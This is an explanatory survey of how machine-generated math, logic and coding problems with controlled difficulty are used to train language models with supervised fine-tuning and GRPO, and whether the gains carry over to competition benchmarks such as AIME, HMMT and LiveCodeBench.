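# Synthetic problems of controlled difficulty in math and code training, and whether the gains reach competition benchmarks

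## The training methods and benchmarks involved

Synthetic training problems are machine-generated exercises in mathematics, logic or programming used to train language models. They are cheap, but their main attraction is that the maker can set how hard they are. Sometimes a program takes a difficulty parameter, such as the number of steps the solution needs, and generates any number of problems at that setting. Sometimes researchers instruct a second language model to write harder problems. In both cases, they hope the training will also improve performance on problems written by people, and they usually look for that improvement in high-school mathematics competitions.

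In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built exercises by linking word problems from GSM8K, a grade-school math collection, into chains. In one chain of three problems, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour, earning $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times Weng's earnings. She has half the money, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice that, which leaves her $5 short. James writes letters to two friends twice a week, and the number of pages in each letter equals the number of dollars Betty still needs. The solver must find how many pages he writes in a year (1,040). Each step is easy, but a mistake in any of them makes the final answer wrong, and a program can generate chains of any length.

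Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), was trained first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school math competition, rose from 5.10% to 10.52%. Training on unchained GSM8K problems instead gave a score of 6.88%.

Training on chains of sixth-grade arithmetic problems doubled the model's score on the 2024 exam, from about one and a half problems out of 30 to a little over three. On the 2025 exam, the same model went from 1.77% to 3.02%, or from half a problem to just under one. Motwani and colleagues think the chains taught the model to keep track of intermediate results, a skill that competition problems also require. They may well be right. But the model may already have had most of the ability it needed, and almost any practice would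 have brought some of it out, or the 2024 exam may have happened to suit it. How much of such a gain is learning that carries over to harder problems depends on what the training does to a model and on what the tests contain.

### Imitation and trial and error

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns by imitating written solutions. *Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2026), a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, describes a procedure in which each training example pairs a problem with a finished solution. The model predicts the solution one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the real solution's tokens more probable. The problem statement usually doesn't count towards the prediction error.

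A teacher model, generally stronger than the model in training, often writes those solutions. The solutions also have to suit the model being trained. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Question Begets Question*, found the official AIME solutions too terse for their 7-billion-parameter model and had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write fuller ones. When a model improves after supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions, the improvement may come more from the teacher's reasoning than from the synthetic problems.

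Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only the final answers. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, and a program called a verifier checks whether each one is correct. In mathematics the verifier compares the final answer with the known one; in programming it runs the model's code on test cases. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, with no partial credit. Because the reward ignores the reasoning in a mathematical solution, an attempt can earn 1 by reaching the right answer through a bad argument, or 0 because of a slip in the last line of a good one.

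Most of the open studies turn these rewards into learning with an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) or a close variant of it. Bao and colleagues use a typical version:

1. The model makes eight attempts at one problem.
2. The verifier scores them. Suppose two are correct, which makes the average reward 0.25.
3. The algorithm subtracts that average from each reward. The correct attempts stand at +0.75 and the incorrect ones at −0.25. Dividing by the spread of the group (a standard deviation of 0.43) turns these into about +1.73 and −0.58.
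4. An update to the parameters makes the tokens of the two correct attempts more probable and those of the other six less so, with a cap that discourages large jumps.

Bao and colleagues add a bonus of 0.1 for putting the answer in the right format. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation*, a study from Meta's research laboratory FAIR, skip the division by the spread. In all versions, an attempt counts only relative to the other attempts at the same problem. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing about solving the problem. This is why much of this research focuses on matching difficulty to the learner.

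### One attempt or many

Test scores are reported as pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For example, if a model solves the three problems on a test in 50%, 10% and 0% of its attempts, its pass@1 is the average, 20%. Given eight attempts at each problem, it has a 99.6% chance of solving the first (1 − 0.5⁸), a 57% chance of solving the second (1 − 0.9⁸) and no chance of solving the third. The same model's pass@8 is the average of these chances, about 52%.

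*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) reports that one trained model scored 6.3% at pass@1, 20.0% at pass@8 and 33.3% at pass@32 on the 2026 AIME. The model rarely succeeds on a single try, but with 32 tries at each problem it solves about a third of them at least once.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed the AIME 2024 problems that a base model (one that has not yet had any reinforcement learning) could sometimes guess without reasoning. They then manually reviewed the solutions that had led to correct answers on the hardest remaining problems, and found that the base model sometimes produced valid reasoning even there. Training can therefore raise pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, a good deal just by making rare successes more frequent, and pass@1 alone doesn't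 show whether the model has gained a new skill. The usual check, though imperfect, is pass@k at large k, which measures the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

### The tests

GSM8K is the easiest of the common mathematics tests. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes it as a set of about 8,500 human-written word problems, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing, that typically take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 83% of the problems before Motwani and colleagues trained it.

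MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH, which has 12,500 competition problems according to *KACE* (2026). *TeamTR* (2026) reports that MATH covers seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty. People in the field now treat MATH-500 as an easy test, which is a bit misleading because a better score on it is still a better score on competition problems. Those problems are much easier than AIME's, though. The same 3-billion-parameter model started at 64.2% on MATH-500 and at 5.1% on AIME 2024.

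AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is for students who place in roughly the top 5% of an earlier contest. They get three hours to solve 15 problems without calculators. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can grade it by exact match and a blind guess is almost never right. The organisers set two papers a year, and model testers combine them into 30-problem sets such as the UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2026*. Each problem in such a set is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small gains need careful statistics. Vals AI, a testing company, gives the historical median for human entrants on its *AIME* benchmark page as 4 to 6 correct answers out of 15, or 27% to 40%. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored well below that after training on the chained arithmetic.

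Two other common sources of hard problems are HMMT and OlympiadBench. HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, is another high-school contest. *USA* (2026) uses problems from its February 2026 round, which MathArena transcribed from the official papers and corrected by hand. OlympiadBench is broader. Its paper's title, as cited in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), describes it as a benchmark of olympiad-level scientific problems in two languages, with images as well as text.

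The standard programming benchmark is LiveCodeBench, where a solution counts as correct if its code passes the tests. Researchers choose a range of dates and use the problems from that period. Sancaktar and colleagues calculate their overall score on 454 problems from August 2024 to May 2025. They also report separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems from May 2023 to January 2025. These separate scores are useful because an overall average can rise through gains on easy problems alone.

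The easier benchmarks are GSM8K, MATH-500 and the easy split of LiveCodeBench, and the competition benchmarks are AIME, HMMT, the olympiad collections and the hard programming splits. The claim that needs testing is that training on generated problems also raises scores on the competition benchmarks.

### The shortage of real problems

The obvious alternative is to train on real competition problems, but there are not many of them. Bao and colleagues collected all 1,005 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them, and tested it on the 60 problems from 2025 and 2026. The model scored 5.6% before this training. Supervised fine-tuning raised its score to 9.5%, and GRPO on the same problems raised it to 11.5%. Longer training did not reliably help. In one run, the score peaked at 13.65% after 200 updates and fell to 12.08% by update 500.

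A run of 500 updates is too short to show on its own that more training on the old problems would not have helped. In a more informative experiment, Bao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write about 5,000 new problems in the style of the old ones and trained for about 2,400 more updates. The final score was 12.05%. The average reward on the training problems rose from about 0.28 to 0.54 over that run, but the model hardly improved on problems it had never seen.

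Programming has far more real problems, but the gains from training on them plateau in a similar way. Sancaktar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B Base on 25,000 real coding problems and, separately, on 81,000. The gains levelled off early both times, and tripling the number of problems made little difference. They suspect that the problems lack variety and structure. They also point to the mix of difficulty in real collections. The model cannot yet solve the very hard problems and so cannot learn from them, while the very easy ones dominate the early updates as the model's attempts grow increasingly alike.

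Programs that generate problems remove the limit on supply. In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) released more than 100 of them, each with its own verifier and with settings such as the number of nodes in a graph or the degree of a polynomial. They argue against fixed collections because human-written problems are expensive, scraped ones are unreliable, and a model can memorise either, whereas a generator keeps producing new problems and can make them harder as the model improves. They seem right about supply, but that does not settle whether the plateau goes away, because the 5,000 extra problems that did so little for Bao and colleagues were also synthetic. The kind of problem and when the model sees it must matter at least as much as the number of problems.

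### AIME and the strongest models

The strongest models now score close to 100% on AIME, so it is a hard test only for the small models used in most of these studies. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models because scores had saturated. In the company's last update, in April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 98.13% on the 2024 and 2025 exams. On the 2026 exam, the top score in LLM Reference's tracker, *AIME 2026*, is 99.2%. The lowest-scoring of the 35 models it tracks got 29.3%, far above the 16.5% that Bao and colleagues reached with their best method.

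Model size is only part of the explanation. In *Agentic Proposing* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model scored 85.0% on AIME 2025 before training on synthetic problems and 91.6% after. Output length also matters. Bao and colleagues cut off each attempt at 3,072 tokens, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used about 10,700 per question in Vals AI's test. So AIME is hard for a particular group of models, mostly small and mostly a generation or two old, working under tight limits. Raising such a model's score from 5% to 10% may reveal a lot about how models learn, but it is weak evidence about what the same method would do for a model that starts at 95%.

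Testers who want to separate the strongest models have moved to research mathematics, where scores on some tests are also approaching the maximum. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, and 88% on the fourth and hardest. At the start of 2026, the company's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on that fourth tier. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project in which mathematicians grade AI proofs, gave five systems ten research problems whose known solutions run to at most 12 pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, and a system that academics had built around it solved nine. The one entrant with an open-weight model, Kimi K3, solved none. Epoch AI's newest test uses only unsolved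 problems. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026.

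## What makes a problem difficult, and how difficulty is measured

Motwani and colleagues control difficulty by changing how many word problems they link together, so they know without running a model that a chain of five is harder than a chain of two. Most problems have no such setting. Researchers estimate the difficulty of an AIME-style problem by inspecting its structure, asking a person or a model to judge it, or having models attempt it and counting the successes. These measures often disagree, so the choice of measure affects which problems end up in the training set.

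### Structural parameters

The number of steps, the depth of nesting, the number of variables and the size of the numbers are structural parameters, which stay the same whoever attempts the problem. Some researchers want a structural measure that would apply to any problem. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes one, LoRe, which defines complexity as the minimum number of computational steps a problem requires. Counts are less exact for competition problems. In *CogAtom*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) broke solved problems into small units of reasoning and built new problems from ten units each, because by their count human-written olympiad problems combine 8 to 12 core concepts.

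Multiplying two 40-digit numbers by the school method takes 1,600 single-digit multiplications, plus the additions. By step count, this is far harder than any AIME problem, but it requires no insight. A calculator program does it instantly, while a language model without one will probably make a mistake. If the model gets each single-digit multiplication right 99.9% of the time, it gets all 1,600 right only about 20% of the time.

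A problem can be hard even when its solution is short, as with one from the 1988 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to prove that if a and b are positive whole numbers and ab + 1 divides a² + b², the quotient is a perfect square. The standard solution fits on a page and uses school algebra, but the solver has to think of replacing one pair of numbers with a smaller pair that has the same quotient, and repeating this until the pair can't get any smaller. Measuring difficulty by the number of steps would rank this problem below many homework problems.

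Structural parameters therefore work best within one kind of problem. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of reasoning steps in each problem with its difficulty for thousands of models. The rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) was 0.49 for GSM8K, whose problems are much alike, and −0.08 for MATH. The MATH comparison included only problems from the hardest of the five levels, which puts step counts at a slight disadvantage, but the result is still poor.

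### Solve rates

The solve rate measures difficulty without explaining what makes a problem hard. The model attempts the problem several times, and the verifier counts the successes. This is the most relevant measure for training because it comes from the model being trained. But an estimate from a few attempts is noisy. A model that solves a problem 25% of the time will fail all eight attempts in a batch about 10% of the time. The true rate also changes as the model improves, or when it is given a different output limit or a calculator, which would take the 40-digit multiplication from nearly impossible to trivial.

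Faulty problems are a more serious issue because their solve rates make them look hard. If the answer key is wrong or the conditions contradict each other, no sound attempt will earn a reward, so the solve rate is zero, the same as for an unsolved research problem. Selecting the problems with the lowest solve rates will therefore collect faulty ones along with hard ones, so pipelines that generate problems usually filter for faults.

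### Item response theory

A solve rate describes one model. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, combines the results of many test-takers to estimate how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is. Kordi and colleagues used language models as the test-takers. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the chance that model j solves problem i is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

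where θⱼ is the model's ability and βᵢ is the problem's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. A model one point above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model one point below it has a 27% chance.

Suppose 100 weak models (ability −1), 100 middling models (0) and 100 strong models (1) attempt a problem, and 89 of the 300 solve it.

- If the difficulty were 0, the formula would predict 27 + 50 + 73 = 150 successes, which is too many.
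- If it were 2, the prediction would be 5 + 12 + 27 = 44, which is too few.
- A difficulty of 1 gives 12 + 27 + 50 = 89, so the estimate is 1.

The abilities aren't known in advance either, so the fitting program adjusts abilities and difficulties together until the predictions match the real results as closely as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point of the scale is a convention.

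When every model has attempted every problem, this procedure ranks the problems in the same order as counting how many models solved each one. It is more useful when some models haven't attempted some problems. If only the hundred strong models attempted a problem and 50 of them solved it, its difficulty is also 1, although its raw success rate of 50% makes it look much easier than the first problem, which has a rate of 30%.

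Kordi and colleagues used public test results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, covering 5,870 models for GSM8K and 4,437 for MATH. They needed a dependable difficulty ranking because they wanted to train models on one band of difficulty at a time. The ranking seems dependable, since a random quarter of the models produced almost the same order as the full set, and two newer Qwen3 models that were not used in the fit did worse on the bands with higher estimated difficulty.

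The estimates do not explain why a question is hard. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) uses the same formula to separate hard questions from easy ones, then has language models propose explanations for the difference and keeps those that best predict the difficulty of new questions.

More elaborate versions of item response theory add parameters for lucky guesses and for a ceiling on even the best model's chance of success. Kordi and colleagues tried several but returned to the simple version. With four parameters, questions that no model could answer landed in the middle of the difficulty scale, presumably because a low ceiling could explain the failures without high difficulty. The simple version puts these questions at the hard end, which makes sense for hard questions but also places faulty ones there. In the hardest tenth of GSM8K, they found five problems with wrong answers, under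 4% of the group, and concluded that such errors could not explain the overall ranking.

Some of the remaining cases are odd. One of the hardest-ranked questions is a third-grade science question about what happens when a force pushes a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong. This may be a real weakness in the models, but the answer is so obvious that an error in the answer key or the grading seems at least as likely. In contrast, a college question about classifying a newly discovered enzyme was very easy for models.

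### Asking for a rating

Art of Problem Solving, an organisation that trains competition students, has a scale from 1 to 10 for contest problems, and some researchers have language models assign the ratings. This takes one short query per problem and needs no answer key. *RIDE* (2025) compares human ratings on this scale with difficulty estimated by item response theory from the results of 35 models on 2,000 questions, and finds a rank correlation of only 0.34. Problems that people rate higher tend to be harder for models, but there are many exceptions.

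Asking a language model to rate difficulty adds another source of error. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that models are poor direct judges of how hard school students will find a multiple-choice math question. Having models play a class of students and fitting an item response model to their answers worked better. The resulting difficulty estimates correlated with real students' results at up to 0.75 in grade 4 and 0.82 in grade 12. Models that were weaker at math gave better predictions, which makes sense because a model that gets everything right cannot separate easy questions from hard ones.

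Models do seem to contain much of the information about how difficult a problem is. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), linear probes recover human difficulty ratings from the internal activations of 60 models, even though models do badly when asked for a rating directly. The probes recover difficulty labels derived from models' performance less well, and that signal weakens further during GRPO training. The paper's explanation is that automated labels go out of date as the model improves.

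To choose their starting problems, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o score each candidate three times on a five-point rubric and kept those that averaged at least 3. Averaging reduces the random variation between scores, but if GPT-4o consistently scores long problems as though they were deep, their average will still be too high.

### Solution length and disagreement

Harder problems often have longer solutions. In *ScaleDiff* (2025), the problems that a model classes as simple mostly have very short solutions, while those it classes as difficult have longer ones. Kordi and colleagues found that the length of the written answer correlated with difficulty at 0.56 in MATH, the strongest correlation of any human-based measure they tried, but at −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The length of a written solution also depends on its author's habits, as Bao and colleagues found with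 the terse official solutions to AIME. Counting the tokens that one fixed model uses avoids that problem, but the 40-digit multiplication would still get a very high count, and so might a contradictory problem on which the model keeps repeating the same reasoning.

Disagreement among a model's solutions is another measure of difficulty that needs no answer key. If a model writes eight solutions and four of them give the most common answer, that answer has a share of 50%. A low share suggests a hard problem. *QueST* (2025) uses an average of these shares to define the difficulty of generated programming problems.

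For *CogAtom*, Chen and colleagues instead counted how often two different models gave the same answer, and recorded how many tokens they used:

| Problem set | Same answer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 5,260 |
| CogAtom | 67.5% | 3,022 |
| MathScale | 68.6% | 2,103 |
| NuminaMath | 86.3% | 1,954 |

CogAtom's generated problems come closest to AIME on both model disagreement and response length, though a noticeable gap remains. MathScale, an earlier synthetic set, is about as hard as CogAtom by disagreement but close to the easiest set in the table by length. Some of its problems may have defects that cause the two models to disagree without making either model's responses longer.

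Disagreement and solve rate together can help identify faulty problems. If the solve rate is zero but every attempt gives the same answer, the answer key is probably wrong. If the problem is missing a condition, the attempts are more likely to give different answers. Neither pattern is proof, because a valid problem can also lead every attempt to the same wrong answer, and such a problem looks easy when difficulty is measured by disagreement.

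### Requested and realised difficulty

When a researcher tells a language model to write a "hard" problem, the word is only a request. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A self-evolving multi-role collaborative framework with fine-grained difficulty guidance*, measured how often the result lives up to it. They made 90 requests for Chinese high-school problems at four levels. Gemini 3.0 Pro then graded each problem on eight features, such as the real-world context and the traps it contains, and a formula turned the grades into a difficulty score:

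D = (σ₁x₁ + σ₂x₂ + … + σ₈x₈) / 8

Here xᵢ is the grade on feature i and σᵢ is that feature's weight. If all the weights were 1, a problem with grades 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2 would score 11/8, or about 1.4. Each level corresponds to a range of scores.

Sun and colleagues' basic setup, built on Qwen3-32B, received only the name of a difficulty level. It produced a problem of the requested difficulty for 94.74% of Easy requests (18 of 19) and 32% of Medium ones (8 of 25). It matched none of the 20 Expert requests, and its problems for those were two levels too easy on average, typically Medium. When they translated each level into specific features for the generator to build in, Medium matches rose to 68%. Even the best of their three setups, in which a stronger model criticised the drafts, matched only 23.08% of Hard requests (6 of 26) and 20% of Expert requests (4 of 20).

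They suspect that commercial models default to simple problems because those are easier to get right. That seems plausible, since there are many more ways to get a hard problem wrong. The judge graded the same eight features that the better prompts had asked for, so the improvement shows only that the generator followed its instructions more closely. Nobody checked whether solvers found the problems harder. *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025) describes a check with a similar weakness, in which GPT-4o wrote 385 "hard" programming problems and later classified them again without seeing the label. The two labels could match every time even if the model's standard for difficulty were wrong.

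*GaokaoMathGen* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a solver to measure the difficulty of generated problems modelled on the last and hardest ones on the Gaokao, China's college entrance examination. Each request specified the skills and methods involved, the central mathematical fact, the key step that leads to it, and a target difficulty of 7 or 8 on an eight-level scale. Invalid problems can draw long answers just as hard ones can, so a quality filter came before the solver. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored problems from 1 to 5 on clarity, coherence and mathematical validity, and a problem passed if it averaged at least 3 with no score of 2 or lower. Of the 609 candidates from four language models that received complete scores, 475 (78.0%) passed, with rates ranging from 59.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 94.1% for GPT-5.4.

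A single fixed model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, then solved every problem that had passed. It used an average of 18,909 tokens on target-7 problems and 22,996 on target-8 problems, an increase of 21.6%, and the average rose for each of the four generators. The requested level therefore has an effect, but the same level does not mean the same difficulty for every generator. GPT-5.4's level-7 problems took more tokens (21,078) than DeepSeek-V3.2's level-8 problems (20,198). The number of skills and methods in the request had almost no correlation with token use (0.067), although two neighbouring levels left little variation to explain.

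Chen and colleagues gave a high-school mathematics teacher the 60 problems generated by GPT-5.4 on which the solver used the most tokens. The teacher judged all 60 hard enough to be the last or second-to-last problem on the exam. One had a severe logical flaw (an ambiguous link between its parts), and 21 had minor faults such as nonstandard notation. This is good evidence that long solver outputs were not mainly a sign of broken problems, at least for the best of the four generators. But the teacher saw none of the problems that took the solver few tokens, so the audit cannot show that problems with longer outputs are harder for people, or that a person would notice any difference between levels 7 and 8. Chen and colleagues say that the audit does not estimate the quality of the whole collection.

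### Problems solved on a later attempt

Some researchers directly reward a generator for writing problems that are hard but still within reach. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked an AI research agent called Arbor to improve a pipeline that writes AIME-style problems. The pipeline's score was pass@4 minus pass@1 for a solver based on GPT-5.5, averaged over the problems. A problem raises the score if the solver tends to fail on a single attempt but succeed at least once in four.

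For a problem with solve rate p, the expected gap is 1 − (1 − p)⁴ − p. It is zero when the solver always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at about 47 percentage points when the solve rate is 37%. A problem with a contradiction or a wrong answer key therefore gets no reward, which is a clear advantage over rewarding low solve rates.

On 96 held-out problems, Arbor raised the gap from 1.04 to 20.83 points, equivalent to the solver missing at first and then solving 20 problems instead of 1. One of the agent's ideas was to find families of problems whose pass@4 was close to 0 or 1 and re-sample them to bring them into the target range.

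The gap does not show which side of the peak a problem is on. Solve rates of 8% and 79% both give a gap of about 21 points, so a set with that average could be very hard or fairly easy for GPT-5.5. The score also does not distinguish ambiguity from difficulty. If a problem has two reasonable readings and the solver picks the one in the answer key 37% of the time, the problem earns the highest possible reward, even if both readings are easy.

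## Programs that generate problems at a chosen difficulty

A generator avoids much of the trouble with requested difficulty because its difficulty level is a number that changes what the program produces. The same program can also work out the correct answer. Most generators have three parts: a text template with gaps, a sampler that fills the gaps at random within limits that depend on the level, and a verifier.

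A small counting problem shows how they fit together. Its template could be:

> A city's streets form a square grid with d blocks on each side. A courier travels from the south-west corner, (0, 0), to the north-east corner, (d, d), moving only north or east. The crossings at [list] are closed. How many routes are there?

The difficulty parameter is d. For every whole number k from 2 to d, the sampler randomly closes one crossing whose larger coordinate is k, but never (k, k). The crossings for each k form an L-shaped strip, so raising d by one adds a strip of streets to the north and east of the old grid and closes one more crossing.

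To find the answer, the program assigns 1 to the starting crossing and works outwards. The number of routes to every other open crossing is the sum of the numbers for its western and southern neighbours, and a closed crossing gets 0. The verifier extracts the whole number from the solver's reply and compares it with the number at the far corner.

| Level | Closed crossings | Routes |
|---|---|---|
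| 2 | (2, 1) | 3 |
| 3 | (2, 1), (1, 3) | 7 |
| 4 | (2, 1), (1, 3), (4, 2) | 18 |

Every problem has at least one route, because the courier can go either way round a single block to get from (k − 1, k − 1) to (k, k), and the sampler can close only one of those two ways. Without a guarantee like this, a generator needs a separate check to throw out impossible problems.

Level 2 has only four problems, level 4 has 192 and level 10 has about 1.9 billion, so a model that trains for long on level 2 can memorise the answers. *PuzzleClone* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found less variety among easier problems. It encoded 86 puzzles by hand, generated 1,000 variants of each and removed duplicates that differed only in names and wording. This left 83,657 puzzles, and the duplicates were mostly among the easier ones. To catch encoding mistakes before generating variants, it fed the original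 puzzle's values into each program and checked that the program reproduced the known answer.

### Harder problems that contain easier ones

In the courier problem, each level contains the one before. Working through the level-4 grid crossing by crossing also gives the level-2 answer at (2, 2) and the level-3 answer at (3, 3). Nesting levels this way is a sensible rule for generators in general. If the easier problem is part of the harder one, a model that reliably solves the harder one can also solve the easier one, and its solve rate should fall steadily as the level rises. A steady decline matters most when a program raises the level automatically during training, as in RLVE, a collection of 400 hand-built generators.

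Some of the tasks in Reasoning Gym, the open library of generators, follow the rule naturally. In one, the model must list the numbers in a square table in a clockwise spiral from the top-left corner. After one trip round the edge of a 10-by-10 table, the same problem remains on an 8-by-8 table.

Other settings in the library were chosen less carefully. Stojanovski and colleagues list an easy and a hard setting for each task. For counting the 1s in a number's binary form, the easy range runs from 1 to 2,147,483,647 and the hard range from 1 million to 100 million. Half the numbers in the easy range have 31 binary digits, while none in the hard range has more than 27, so the hard setting is probably easier. For splitting a string into palindromes, the easy and hard settings are identical. Such mistakes are easy to make when one person writes the settings for a hundred tasks, and measuring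 solve rates at each level is the obvious way to find them.

A drawback of the containment rule is that making a problem harder tends to mean making it longer. In the courier problem, raising d above 2 never requires a new idea.

Generator designers also look for tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number takes a lot of computation, but checking them takes only multiplication. The program can often start from the answer and build the problem from it. In *LogicPuzzleRL*, Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) make a Sudoku by filling in the whole grid and then deleting digits, while a solver confirms that only one solution remains. Easy checking matters because reinforcement learning requires so many checks. In *SynLogic*, a set of 35 logic tasks, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) draw 16 attempts at each of 128 puzzles per batch, which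 makes 2,048 answers to check.

The answer should also be hard to guess. In one of Wong and colleagues' puzzles, the model has to decide whether a graph is connected, and a blind guess is right half the time. The verifier then rewards many responses whose reasoning did not lead to the answer.

### Reasoning Gym's transfer experiments

Reasoning Gym's generators cover ten categories. The largest are algorithms (32 generators) and games (18). Smaller groups cover algebra, geometry, graphs and logic, and two generators involve working out what a piece of code does. The hard problems are often just larger versions of the easy ones. In one task, the solver runs the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The easy setting is one step on a 10-by-10 grid, and the hard setting is two steps on a 50-by-50 grid.

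Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on one category at a time and tested it on the others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised the algebra score to 45.6%. A few scores fell slightly, including those on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles written out as text.

They read this as evidence that reasoning skills carry over between domains. The games result makes that a bit doubtful, because the model's progress on the games stalled early, yet its algebra score still nearly doubled. It may have learned something simpler, such as how to format an answer so that the verifier accepts it. The geometry tasks require a strict format (decimals to three places, only the answer, a degree symbol for angles), and a starting score of 0.8% looks more like a formatting problem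 than total ignorance of geometry.

They then trained two models on the algebra, arithmetic and geometry generators together and tested them on ordinary benchmarks:

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 77.1% | 77.6% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 76.2% | 76.7% | 48.5% | 58.2% |

The standard error of each GSM8K score is about 1.2 points, so both half-point gains are well within chance. The 9.7-point gain on MATH is far too large to be chance. But Motwani and colleagues measured 64.2% on MATH-500 for the same Qwen model before any training. The problem sets and prompts differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, the trained model scored below that 64.2%, which suggests that some of the 9.7 points came from putting answers in a format that this test's grader could parse. Neither model was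 tested on a competition exam such as AIME.

### Starting from the symbolic form of an existing problem

Hand-written generators produce only the kinds of problem their programmers thought of. An alternative is to turn existing word problems into small programs and alter those programs. Yeo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,500 problems from GSM8K in *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations*. Suppose the original problem is to find the price of three tickets when one costs $12.

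1. A language model (GPT-5-mini) translates the problem into code for SymPy, a program that does exact algebra. Here the code would be total = 3 × 12.
2. The language model rewrites the code according to a prompt, perhaps "make the price unknown and include a fraction". The result might be 3p + 2(p/2) = 48.
3. SymPy solves the new equation and gets p = 12.
4. The language model turns the equation back into words: a family pays $48 for three adult tickets and two child tickets at half price, so what does an adult ticket cost?

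Yeo and colleagues adapt the prompt in step 2 to the model being trained. They generate a batch of 16 problems, have this student model try them, and ask a language model to criticise the prompt. The language model favours problems that the student gets wrong, within limits on length and clarity. They revise the prompt a few times (up to four for the smaller student, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model) and then use four different prompts to produce 6,000 new problems.

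Yeo and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check the finished problems, and the symbolic method and plain rewording produced similar shares of valid ones. The symbolic method computes answers with SymPy instead of having a language model solve its own problems. This guarantees that the answer fits the equation, but step 4 can still drop a condition or make it ambiguous.

The symbolic method did produce more varied problems. When GPT-5-mini reworded a problem about Liza buying butter for cookies, the new versions were all still about Liza, butter and cookies. The versions that went through SymPy had new characters and situations.

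The 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores after GRPO were:

| Training data | Average of seven tests | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems only | 51.40% | 79.45% | 54.73% | 3.33% |
| Plus problems made with the prompt "Modify this word problem" | 53.27% | 80.97% | 54.93% | 6.67% |
| Plus problems from the adaptive symbolic method | 54.71% | 81.50% | 54.93% | 6.67% |

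The full method raises the average by 3.3 points, but a one-line prompt with no algebra program and no adaptation achieves more than half of that gain. Five of the seven tests are GSM8K or variations on it. On the two harder tests, the adaptive symbolic problems did exactly as well as the simple rewordings, and both raised AIME from one correct answer to two. The method seems useful for making a small model more dependable at grade-school problems, but these scores provide hardly any evidence that it helps with anything harder.

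Adding MATH problems to the raw material gave slightly larger gains. The average rose from 52.37% to 56.18% and MATH-500 from 59.96% to 61.17%, while the number of correct AIME answers stayed at two.

### Training on logic puzzles and testing on mathematics

Logic puzzles are a stricter test of transfer because they share little content with a mathematics exam. In knights and knaves, each character either always tells the truth (a knight) or always lies (a knave), and the solver has to say which is which. In a two-character example from *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025), Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

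If Oliver were a knave, his statement would be false, which is possible only if Zoey is a knave too. But then Zoey's claim that Oliver is not a knight would be true, and knaves can't say anything true. So Oliver is a knight, his statement is true, and Zoey is a knave. The number of characters (2 to 8) and the complexity of their statements set the difficulty. A program can check every combination of knights and knaves, since eight characters allow only 256.

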